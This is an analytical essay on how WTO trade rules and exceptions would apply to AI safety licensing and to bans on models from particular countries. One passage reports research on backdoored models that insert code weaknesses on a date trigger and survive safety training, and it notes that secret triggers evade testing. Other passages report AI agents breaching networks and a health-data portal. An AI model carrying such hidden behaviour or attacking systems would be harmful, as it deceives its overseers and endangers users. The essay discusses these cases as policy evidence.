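Preventing a biological attack or a cyberattack on a hospital clearly protects life. An attack on banks or the tax office might kill nobody, so public order would be the better defence for a requirement meant to prevent one. GATS allows that defence only where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Mishra (2021), in *International Trade Law and Data Ethics*, calls this a high threshold but expects panels to let governments decide which interests are fundamental.

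Because GATT doesn't mention public order, a government regulating servers with models installed might rely on the public morals exception instead. Panels have read that term very broadly. Mishra notes that they have applied it to a Colombian tariff meant to combat money laundering and to Brazilian measures to widen access to digital technology. Both governments lost at the next step, so a broad reading of the aim helps only to a limited extent.

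A government could also argue that its licence helps to enforce another law, such as a criminal ban on making biological weapons. The complainant would ask whether the licence enforces that ban or just pursues a similar goal. This argument works better as a supplement to the life and health exception than as the main defence.

### Proving that a measure is necessary

A panel judges necessity much as it does under the TBT Agreement, but it also weighs how important the aim is. If the complainant proposes a less restrictive alternative, the government has to show that the alternative would protect people less well or isn't reasonably available.

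Thailand failed this test in 1990, under the GATT system that preceded the WTO. The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, a digest of early rulings, describes the case. Thailand had banned cigarette imports, arguing in part that additives might make American cigarettes more harmful than Thai ones. The panel heard an expert from the World Health Organization, accepted that smoking was a serious danger, and said that governments may put health before trade. But Thailand still sold its own cigarettes, and the panel found that it could instead have used labelling rules, ingredient disclosure and advertising bans that applied to every brand. If a country excluded foreign AI models but left a similar domestic one on sale, a panel would likewise find that it could have tested them all instead.

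The contribution of requirement 1, evaluation with access to the weights, depends partly on how the institute carries it out. Mishra points out that forced disclosure of algorithms can weaken the security of the product a government wants to make safe. If thieves stole the weights from the institute, the evaluation would have caused the harm it was meant to prevent. The government should be ready to show that its security is good, or that it tests models on the developers' computers.

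The complainant would most likely propose letting developers or private auditors certify the models as an alternative. Mishra expects panels to treat such schemes as additions to regulation for now, because governments may doubt that the schemes are robust. She thinks this could change as the methods improve.

### A shrimp import ban that survived after revision

Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles in their nets. A turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch, lets turtles out while keeping most of the shrimp. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its own trawlers to use the devices or shorten their tows. In 1989 Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, except from countries the government certified. After a court ordered the government to enforce the ban worldwide from May 1996, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. According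 to *US–Shrimp*, a commentary on the case, the United States did not explicitly dispute the breach of GATT and relied entirely on Article XX.

In October 1998, the WTO Appellate Body accepted the aim of a US import ban on shrimp caught with methods that could harm sea turtles. The United States relied on a paragraph about conserving exhaustible natural resources, which requires only that a measure "relates to" conservation. The ban met that test, and American trawlers faced similar restrictions at home.

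The ban failed under the chapeau because of how officials applied it. They certified a country only if its rules were essentially the same as the American ones, which the Appellate Body called "a rigid and unbending standard". They turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats had used the approved devices, although refusing that shrimp did not protect turtles. The United States gave countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt and others four months. It had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious effort to negotiate one with the complainants. Countries denied certification received no hearing and no written reasons.

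The United States kept the statute and rewrote the guidelines in July 1999. A country could now qualify with a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, even if it used other methods. If officials expected to refuse a country, they had to explain why and suggest how to correct the problem. Importers could bring in shrimp from an uncertified country if the boats had used the devices. American diplomats also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

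Malaysia challenged the revised ban, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in October 2001, because that requirement would have let any country at the talks block the measure by refusing to sign. It held that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate an agreement were enough, as long as they continued. Malaysia also objected that the United States had set the conditions alone. The Appellate Body replied that measures under Article XX often make market access depend on a policy that the importing country chose by itself.

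The example statute's country exclusion has the same faults as the first American guidelines. It shuts out a model from a listed country even if the model would pass every test and its developer protects the weights well. To defend the list under the general exceptions, the government would have to judge foreign oversight by its results and admit individual models that met the standard.

The duty to negotiate probably matters more for weight security than for evaluation. The Appellate Body stressed that turtles migrate through many countries' waters, so protecting them takes cooperation. Protecting weights on foreign servers also takes cooperation, whereas a country hardly needs a treaty to test a model that a company wants to sell there.

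### A seal ban with an uneven exemption

In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal products because the public was disgusted by how hunters kill seals. Hunters often shoot the animals from a distance on unstable ice, or stun them before bleeding and skinning them, according to the *Editors' Introduction* (2015) to a symposium on the case. The EU exempted products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, and from small hunts meant to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained to the WTO. Virtually all seal products from Greenland, where almost 90 percent of people are Inuit, qualified for the first exemption, but most Canadian and Norwegian products did not because they came from commercial hunts. The EU had therefore breached most-favoured-nation treatment. The exemption for managing marine resources also breached national treatment, and the EU did not appeal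 that finding, according to the WTO's summary.

The EU argued that its ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals. Canada replied that Europeans tolerate similar suffering in slaughterhouses and in other kinds of hunting. The WTO's Appellate Body held in May 2014 that a government doesn't have to treat every comparable moral concern alike. It also accepted that the ban was necessary, even though the panel had little data on the ban's effects and relied mainly on its design and expected operation. By similar reasoning, an AI regulator shouldn't have to restrict every other source of dangerous knowledge, such as textbooks, before it restricts models.

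The indigenous exemption then failed under the chapeau. Inuit hunts can cause the same suffering as commercial ones, but the EU had done nothing to reduce the suffering in Inuit hunts. The exemption's wording was so vague that some commercial hunts could qualify. The EU could also have done more to help Canadian Inuit use the exemption.

As the ASIL commentary predicted, the EU was able to correct these faults while keeping the ban. In 2015 it dropped the marine management exemption and required indigenous hunters to reduce suffering as far as their traditions and livelihoods allowed. It also agreed with Canada on a way for Canadian indigenous hunters to sell their products in Europe.

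*Contrasting Views on the Seal Products Decision* (2014) quotes two opposite reactions to the ruling. Global Trade Watch, a division of Public Citizen, said the WTO had added seals to the animals that national laws cannot protect. The European Commission said the WTO had confirmed the EU's right to ban seal products on moral grounds. The Commission's account was more accurate, because Europe still bans products from commercial hunts.

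### Who can be exempt from an AI safety law

Brazil's dispute over retreaded tyres shows how an exemption can undo a health measure. A retreaded tyre is a worn tyre with a new outer layer, and it soon becomes waste. Discarded tyres collect rainwater where dengue-carrying mosquitoes breed, and they give off toxic smoke if they burn. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres in 2000, but later exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled in favour of Uruguay. The European Communities complained to the WTO in 2005.

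In December 2007 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect life and health, but it found that the Mercosur exemption failed under the chapeau. The panel had excused the exemption because few tyres came in under it. The Appellate Body said the small number didn't matter, because Brazil's reason for the exemption had nothing to do with health and the exemption worked against the ban's purpose. Brazilian courts had let companies import used tyres and retread them at home, which also counted against Brazil. In 2009 Brazil extended the ban to used and retreaded tyres from every country.

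The seal ruling was a little more flexible. It described the link between an exemption and the measure's aim as "one of the most important factors", so an exemption with another purpose may still be allowed. The government still has to limit how much the exemption undermines the main aim.

Suppose the example statute exempted the domestic developer so that it could catch up with foreign competitors. The government would almost certainly lose a trade dispute over the exemption, because helping a company grow doesn't make its model less dangerous. The government could instead exempt every model that scored below a set level on the institute's tests, whoever made it.

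An exemption for a company that supplies the armed forces is easier to defend if it covers only the version of the model that soldiers use. Outside testers might learn military secrets from that version, and the public can't buy it. Neither reason applies to a chatbot that the same company sells to everyone. The government may not need an exemption for the military version, because the national treatment rules of GATT and GATS don't cover what a government buys for its own use.

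Exempting an ally's developers comes closest to Brazil's mistake. Good relations between governments have no bearing on what a model can do. A promise in another treaty may not justify the exemption either, since Brazil lost even though it was obeying a Mercosur ruling. If the real reason is that the ally's institute tests models well, legislators should write that reason into the statute and offer the same exemption to any country with an equally good institute.

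### How often the defence succeeds

*WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel, 2022) counted 48 attempts to use the general exceptions up to February 2022 and found that two had succeeded. Rangel wrote the report for Global Trade Watch, which campaigns to change the WTO's rules. Japan's trade ministry, METI, favours opening markets and writes partly for exporters, and it also finds that most such defences fail.

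The two successes were the revised shrimp ban and the American dolphin-safe label for tuna. Both concerned conservation, where the test of connection is looser. Of the other 46 attempts, eight failed because the tribunal found the exception not relevant enough to consider, nine failed over the measure's aim, and 17 failed over the connection to that aim. Only 14 of the 48 attempts reached the chapeau, and 12 of those (86 percent) failed there.

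Tribunals rarely reject a health or public morals defence because of the measure's aim, and no public morals defence had failed on that ground. Defences based on compliance with other laws made up 35 percent of those that tribunals analysed but 67 percent of the failures over aim, which is another reason not to rely on the licence's link to criminal law.

The total understates how useful the exceptions are. It counts the seal ban as a failure, although the EU kept the ban. It also leaves out France's asbestos ban because Canada had not proved a breach, even though the Appellate Body found that the ban met the health exception. Complainants also tend to choose measures that look protectionist, so a carefully written safety law should have better odds than two in 48. Even so, no government had by then used the health exception to save a measure that breached WTO rules, so an AI regulator relying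 on it might have to be the first to succeed.

### Proving a danger that has not yet caused harm

France could cite many deaths from asbestos, but a government that fears an AI-assisted pandemic has no past deaths to cite. Its advisers might estimate that, without controls, the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people is one in 1,000, which averages out to 1,000 deaths a year. If the chance is really one in a million, the average is one death a year. No such attack has happened, so the government can't use past attacks to judge which estimate is closer.

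The asbestos ruling helps the government in three ways. Canada argued that workers could use asbestos safely with precautions. The Appellate Body held that France was free to choose its level of protection and had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, which precautions could not reliably do. It also held that a government need not quantify the risk and may rely in good faith on qualified scientists who hold a minority view. A country could therefore decide to accept no added risk of an engineered pandemic, even if its trading partners tolerate more, but it would still have to prove that the risk exists.

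Two disputes about precaution arose under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which does not cover AI models. The agreement requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment, but lets them act provisionally when there is too little scientific evidence for one.

In the hormone case, which it lost in 1998, the EU invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The Appellate Body held that the principle did not override the EU's duty to base its ban on a risk assessment. The EU's studies indicated that the hormones could, in general, cause cancer, but had not examined residues in meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body did allow a risk assessment to consider how people behave in practice, including farmers who misuse hormones.

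The EU approved no genetically modified crops between June 1999 and August 2003, and the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged this in *EC – Biotech*. In 2006 the panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. It also ruled against bans that six EU countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. Those countries could not call their bans provisional, because the EU's own scientific committees had found enough evidence to assess the crops and had assessed them favourably. The panel did not rule on whether genetically modified crops are safe in general.

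These rules do not require an AI regulator to produce a formal risk assessment, but they also give it no equivalent right to act provisionally. It must use the available evidence to show that its measure is necessary. The tyre ruling makes this easier, because the Appellate Body recognised that some measures take years to show results. A government can use projections, or reason from hypotheses that it has tested against evidence. The food cases still suggest that a panel would give more weight to tests of the models the law covers than to general warnings about AI. They also suggest that a regulator would find it hard to justify refusing a licence after its own institute had reported no danger.

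The best evidence in late 2026 concerns cyberattacks. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), about tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and planted no weaknesses for them to find. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

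An opponent would point out that the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Hosted models come with safeguards, and many companies have staff who respond to intruders.

The government could answer that a thief with stolen weights would not face any safeguards either. The test is therefore better evidence for the weight-security requirement than for strict licensing of a hosted model with good filters. The setup error is harder to answer, and it would be wise for the government to ask for the test to be repeated without the error before relying on the result.

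Real incidents would help show that the danger exists outside laboratories. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. But Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, and an opponent would cite that to argue that the threat to public order wasn't sufficiently serious.

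The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. An opponent would base its case mainly on this trial. The government could reply that the models dated from mid-2025 and that a trial of that size can miss a modest effect. It could add that in September Anthropic treated its Claude Opus 5.5 model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. The opponent would say that a company's caution doesn't prove its model is dangerous. A new trial with current models would help either side more than further argument about the old one.

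The panel would probably need outside experts to judge this material, as the asbestos panel did. Mishra advises panels to use such experts cautiously and not to redo a government's assessment from the beginning. Independent experts could be hard to find, because many of the people who know these models best work for the developers or for government institutes that test them.

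## National security and bans on models from particular countries

Requirement 4 of the example statute bars every model from a country that the government has listed as lacking adequate oversight of AI developers. The requirement explicitly treats models differently by country, so it breaches most-favoured-nation treatment and the complainant needs no evidence of motive. For goods, it also breaches GATT's general ban on import prohibitions. For hosted models, the complainant must also show that the models compete with each other. The country imposing the ban could have listed an exemption from the GATS most-favoured-nation duty when it joined the WTO, but would now need a waiver from the other members.

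The general exceptions are unlikely to justify a ban on models from listed countries. The ban would exclude even models that pass every safety test, so it would probably fail the chapeau, the opening clause that prohibits arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries. A government would therefore probably have to defend the ban under the security exception.

### What the security exception says

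GATT Article XXI has three paragraphs. The first lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and the last covers action under the United Nations Charter, such as Security Council sanctions. A country ban depends on the middle one, paragraph (b), which the Jean Monnet Program (2025) reprints in its teaching materials. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action falls into one of three categories:

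1. action relating to fissionable materials, the raw material of nuclear weapons;
2. action relating to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that supplies a military establishment;
3. action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

GATS Article XIV bis is almost the same as GATT Article XXI, except that its military category covers services that provision armed forces. It also requires members to inform the WTO's services council as fully as possible about measures they take under it. Neither article has a chapeau, so a government that qualifies doesn't have to treat comparable countries alike.

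The military category could cover a ban on foreign models in weapons or on army bases. It doesn't cover a ban on a chatbot sold to the public, even if some soldiers use it at home. Requirement 4 could therefore be justified only by a war or an emergency.

The United States reads "which it considers" as applying to the whole paragraph, including the three categories, so a government would decide for itself whether an emergency exists. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2022), from the dispute over origin marks, argues that WTO members never agreed to legal review of this right. On the rival reading, the words apply only to whether a measure is necessary, and a panel decides whether one of the categories applies, because otherwise the list would restrict nothing. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* reports that most other members,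 and every panel to consider the question, have rejected the American view.

### Russia's transit restrictions and Saudi Arabia's pirate broadcaster

No WTO panel had interpreted Article XXI before *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, published on 5 April 2019. Ukraine had challenged Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine a security measure.

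The panel held that it did. It then asked whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes don't count unless they raise concerns about defence or public order. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had met this standard since 2014.

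The WTO panel left the rest mostly to Russia. A government chooses which security interests to protect, but it must do so in good faith and explain them more fully the further the situation is from armed conflict. The measure must also have a plausible link to the emergency. Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) calls this last standard "relatively lax", and Russia won the case. *Separating the political from the economic* accepts that the ruling fits the legal text but criticises the plausibility test as circular. It argues that an economic analysis called for stricter scrutiny of Russia's limits on transit.

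Saudi Arabia failed the plausibility test a year later. It and several neighbours had cut relations with Qatar in June 2017, according to WITA, an American trade association. A Saudi-based pirate service called beoutQ was rebroadcasting sports matches for which a Qatari company held the rights. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, whose security exception has the same wording on emergencies. *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020) notes that the panel reused the framework from the Russian case, and a panel interpreting GATS would probably do the same.

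The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia could stop its lawyers from working for the Qatari company, since the aim was to end contact with Qatar. But it found no plausible link between the emergency and the failure to prosecute beoutQ, because prosecution required no dealings with Qatar and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries. *A Look at the WTO Panel Report in 'Saudi Arabia'* (Sanklecha, 2020) describes this as the first time in 73 years that a panel had rejected a security defence. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two governments ended the dispute in 2022 after restoring relations.

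### The 2022 rulings against the United States

In 2018 the United States put extra duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, saying that imports threatened its national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought cases at the WTO. According to Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, the American government argued that worldwide overproduction of steel amounted to an emergency in international relations. On 9 December 2022 the panel held that such an emergency must be comparable in gravity to a war in its effect on international relations, and that overproduction was not. In its 2022 report on China's case, the panel also concluded that the duties breached both most-favoured-nation treatment and American tariff commitments.

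The second ruling came 12 days later. After China tightened its control of Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required goods made there to carry the label "China". *US origin marking requirement on Hong Kong goods held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) reports that the panel found a breach of the most-favoured-nation rule on marks of origin. The panel accepted that the United States and other countries were seriously concerned about Hong Kong. But it took an emergency to mean a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states, and the United States and Hong Kong were still trading and cooperating in most areas.

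The United States rejected both rulings. The trade representative's office said it did not intend to remove the metals duties, according to FX Empire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*. On the Hong Kong labels, a spokesman said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's response to a security threat, according to The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022). The United States appealed both rulings to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear them, so the WTO never adopted either one. Kobayashi (2024), in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, calls this an "empty appeal".

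In 2023, two WTO panels ruled on complaints that the United States had filed in 2018 against China and Türkiye for retaliating against its metal duties. Both countries had defended their own duties as a response to "safeguards", the temporary protection that WTO rules allow against import surges. The panels rejected that defence because they found that the American duties were security measures, not safeguards. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* counts the Chinese case as the first American win in the series of disputes. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkeys Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) says the Turkish ruling "cuts against" the 2022 findings, but they conflict less than that suggests, because a panel can find that a government acted under Article XXI without finding that it met the article's conditions.

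No later ruling appears to have interpreted the exception. ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* explains that the United States relied entirely on a public morals defense when China challenged its clean energy tax credits. The United States lost in January 2026.

The United States now wants WTO members to overrule the panels. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reprints its March proposal for an official interpretation, under which a panel could only note that a government had invoked the exception. An official interpretation needs a three-quarters majority, or 125 of the 166 members, and most have opposed the American reading. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed that a country hurt by a security measure seek compensation for its lost trade instead of asking a panel whether the measure was lawful. The Trump administration's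 proposal omits this idea.

### Treaties that leave the judgement to the state

Some newer treaties give governments the discretion over security measures that the United States would like to read into GATT. The security exceptions in the CPTPP and the USMCA let a government apply measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, without limiting them to listed categories. Under that wording, a panel could at most review whether the government was acting in good faith. A footnote in the US agreement with South Korea rules out even that review by requiring a panel to find that the exception applies once a government invokes it.

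The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, limits its security exception to a list of situations for most purposes, but it expands the WTO's list to cover protection of critical infrastructure such as communications and power. Its clauses on data flows and local servers give governments more freedom, because a government may depart from them for security reasons and other members may not dispute the decision. The EU–UK agreement stays close to the WTO text.

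The American proposal cites such treaties as evidence that governments have always meant to judge their own security. The treaties support the opposite view at least as well, because negotiators who wanted a self-judging exception removed the list or added a footnote, and GATT's drafters did neither.

Each treaty's security exception excuses only breaches of that treaty. If Canada banned Chinese models, China could bring a case at the WTO, where Canada could not rely on the USMCA's wording.

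### Restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Most action against DeepSeek concerns governments' own use of it. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025 (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems at about the same time.

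The Department of Homeland Security issued the more recent American order in late July 2026 and made it public on 19 October. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, and the order also covers other companies' software built on DeepSeek's models. The department was concerned that Chinese authorities could reach sensitive data on servers in China, according to Chan (2026) in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*. It also cited possible malware, as well as research that had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and the security concern a pretext, Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* for the state-run Global Times.

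The order discriminates openly, but China would struggle to challenge it because the WTO's main agreements largely exclude what governments buy for their own use. China has not joined the separate agreement on procurement, so the United States would hardly need the security exception.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data through its public service because it found the company's answers about privacy inadequate. The order applied a law that binds every company, so DeepSeek could fix the problem by complying, an option that a developer on the example statute's list does not have.

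Other American measures are at different stages.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Would it need the security exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force | Hardly |
| China FIREWALL Act and section 1651 of the Senate defence bill, on federal and military use | Proposed | Hardly |
| Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms | Approved by officials but held back | Yes, for limits on exports |
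| Making companies disclose that they use Chinese models | Under discussion | Probably, if it covers only Chinese models |
| A Commerce Department ban on supplying Chinese models to the public | Not adopted | Yes |

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had delayed the Entity List decision to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no change by mid-October. A listing wouldn't in itself stop Americans from using models that DeepSeek has already published.

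The disclosure plan resembles the Hong Kong labels. Officials hope to discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). If companies had to name a Chinese model but not a French one, the Chinese developer would be at a disadvantage. Requiring every company to name the model it uses would give customers the same information and mostly remove the most-favoured-nation problem.

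The Commerce Department has the power closest to requirement 4. Under a 2019 executive order, it can prohibit dealings in information technology linked to a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, and in 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. In November 2026 AsiaOne reported that officials had stopped short of restricting Chinese AI companies.

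A general ban would be hard to justify under the emergency test. China's president attended a state arrival ceremony at the White House in September, and the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. A panel that followed the Hong Kong ruling would find it difficult to conclude that relations were near breakdown.

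India had a better case in June 2020, when it banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, two weeks after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers. China suggested that the ban broke WTO rules but never brought a complaint. An armed clash makes an emergency much easier to prove, though India would still have had to link the clash to apps for editing photos or sharing videos.

### Three reasons to exclude a country's models

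A government that bans models from a particular country may be worried about espionage, behaviour hidden in the models, or misuse by criminals. These worries fit the security exception to very different degrees.

The risk of espionage depends on where the model runs. If a civil servant pastes a draft treaty into a chatbot hosted in China, Chinese authorities may be able to read it. But if an American cloud company runs the same model's published weights on its own servers, the text need not leave the country. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only this way. Protecting state secrets is clearly an essential security interest, but countries spy on each other in peacetime too, so espionage alone doesn't prove an emergency. Even during an emergency, fear of data collection would be a weak reason to ban a model that sends no data abroad.

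Copying a model's weights also copies any hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hostile government could order a developer to add similar behaviour with a secret trigger. If the trigger were six words in order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁴ possibilities, and testers trying a million a second would need about 32 billion years to try them all. Examining the model's internals might reveal the behaviour sooner, but no method of doing this is reliable.

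The risk of sabotage is the best argument for excluding models by origin, because the danger comes from the developer's government and a test may miss it. It also fits the exception's wording best, since the danger of sabotage by a hostile state grows as relations worsen. The government would still need evidence of the emergency itself. It would also have to decide how to treat models that others have built on a listed country's weights. Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill would cover those "derivative models". Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the Chinese model it uses, but the Anthropic experiment suggests that retraining can't be relied on to remove a hidden trigger.

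Catastrophic misuse fits the security exception worst. A criminal who wants to make a pathogen can use a model from a friendly country as easily as one from a rival. The danger is just as great when all governments are on good terms, so even if it is an emergency, it is not one "in international relations". A ban by origin also does little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and a rule against offering the model for sale won't deter a criminal.

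The example statute relies on the third reason, because it lists countries for lacking oversight of their developers. Suppose it lists two countries. Country A has massed troops on the border and broken off diplomatic relations. Country B is a friendly trading partner that has never passed an AI law. The government could probably defend excluding A's models if it explained how they might be used in an attack. It would almost certainly lose a dispute over B's models, even if B's developers were more careless than A's.

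### National security without an emergency

Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement lists national security as a legitimate objective, and a government can rely on it without a war or emergency. For models supplied as goods, a government could therefore regulate the danger itself. It could prohibit any server whose installed model sends users' data to a foreign government, or require every developer to document how it trained its model and let testers look for hidden triggers.

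Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement doesn't justify requirement 4, the country exclusion. The exclusion probably isn't a technical regulation, so a complainant would challenge it under GATT, where the aims named in the TBT Agreement are not a defence. Even if it were a technical regulation, it would have to satisfy Article 2.1, which forbids unjustified discrimination between countries. The regulator could inspect models more closely if their developers had to obey secret government orders, but it would have to apply that criterion to every country with such a law.

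It is also unsettled whether GATT's security exception can excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement, which has no such article. In the Hong Kong dispute, USTR argued in its *U.S. Second Written Submission* (2021) that it can, and Hong Kong disagreed. The WTO panel did not decide Hong Kong's TBT claim in its 2022 report because it had already found a breach of GATT.

### Whether the exception excuses protectionism

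A government can claim that almost any industry matters for defence. In 1975 Sweden limited shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic footwear industry in case of war. If governments alone judged such claims, the example country could ban models from the home countries of its domestic developer's main competitors and justify the ban on national security grounds.

Security and trade motives are unusually hard to separate in AI. American officials say they fear dependence on Chinese models, but those models also compete with American ones. They are cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and in October they took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The officials also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. That is mainly a complaint about intellectual property. The panel in the Russian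 case said a government may not escape its obligations by relabelling a trade interest as a security interest, and a ban that punished distillation would invite that objection.

The United States replies that litigation over security is futile, because no government will give up a measure it believes it needs. American conduct after 2022 supports this prediction. Defenders of this view add that governments rarely invoked the exception during GATT's first seven decades, even though no panel was reviewing its use. Governments had reason to hold back, since each use made it easier for others to do the same. That restraint has weakened, and American metal duties that also applied to allies such as Norway show how far a government may go when it is sure that nobody can review its decision.

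Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, object that panels concentrate on when a government may act and give too little attention to what it does. A country in a real emergency could therefore ban a rival's translation app almost as easily as a model capable of attacking its power stations. The plausibility test would rarely stop a measure that was merely excessive, although the Saudi ruling shows that it can stop one with no connection to the emergency.

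## What happens when a state loses, and pressure outside the courts

A government that loses at the WTO pays nothing for the harm its law has already done, and it gets time to change the law. If the two sides then disagree about whether the change is good enough, a second panel decides, and the winner can retaliate only if the law still breaches the rules. The winner normally retaliates by raising tariffs on the loser's exports, but the tariffs may not block more trade than the law does.

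Suppose a panel rules against the example statute's country exclusion, and a developer from a listed country would have sold $60 million of access a year without it. The developer's government could raise tariffs until it had shut out about $60 million a year of the example country's goods. It would probably choose products, such as fruit or wine, that come from politically important regions. The developer would get no money from the tariffs.

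### How Congress repealed its meat labels

The clearest case of trade law undoing a domestic rule is *US – COOL*, named after country-of-origin labelling. Congress passed a meat-labelling law in 2002 and revised it in 2008. From that autumn, American shops had to tell customers which countries their beef and pork came from. A cut could carry a purely American label only if the animal was born, raised and slaughtered in the United States. Young cattle and pigs often cross the border from Canada or Mexico for fattening, so their meat got a mixed label.

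The law didn't ban imported animals, but slaughterhouses had to prove where each animal had lived, and keeping foreign animals separate cost money. The cheapest way to comply was to buy only American animals. Some slaughterhouses stopped taking Canadian and Mexican animals or paid less for them, and in December 2008 both countries complained to the WTO.

In June 2012 the Appellate Body accepted that informing shoppers was a legitimate aim, but found that the law violated Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement by discriminating against imported livestock. Farmers and slaughterhouses had to record every stage of an animal's life, but only part of that information appeared on the labels, and meat in restaurants and processed foods needed no label. The burden on foreign livestock was therefore out of proportion to what shoppers learned. An AI law would have a similar fault if it required developers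 to trace the origin of every training document but to tell users only that a model had "mixed sources".

The Department of Agriculture responded in May 2013 by requiring each label to name the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and by barring packers from putting meat of different origins under one label. This gave shoppers more information but made foreign animals even more expensive to handle. The United States lost again, and its appeal failed in May 2015.

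Canada asked to retaliate by more than C$3 billion a year. On 7 December 2015 the arbitrators allowed Canada C$1.05 billion and Mexico US$228 million, or about US$1 billion in total. Canada had already published a list of possible targets that included wine, cherries and mattresses, so companies with no interest in meat labels had a reason to lobby Congress. Eleven days after the decision, Congress repealed the labelling rules for beef and pork as part of a spending bill, and neither country imposed the tariffs.

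The labels faced opposition at home as well as the threat of retaliation. Large American meatpackers had opposed them for years, and a study for the Department of Agriculture had found that their costs exceeded their benefits. The EU's ban on hormone-treated beef had much stronger domestic support. The EU kept it through a decade of American tariffs on goods worth $117 million a year, then settled in 2009 by agreeing to let in more hormone-free beef. A popular AI safety law would probably survive retaliation on that scale too, but a technical licensing rule might not if hardly anyone outside the regulator cared about it.

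### Appealing into the void

The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three of its members hear each appeal. WTO governments fill the seats by consensus, so a single government can keep them empty. The United States blocked one member's reappointment in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017. It complains that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines, treated its own rulings as binding precedent, and created duties that governments had never negotiated. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, and that member's term ended in November 2020.

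A panel report can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block it indefinitely by appealing to a body with no members. The winner then can't get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", and the United States did it with the 2022 security rulings.

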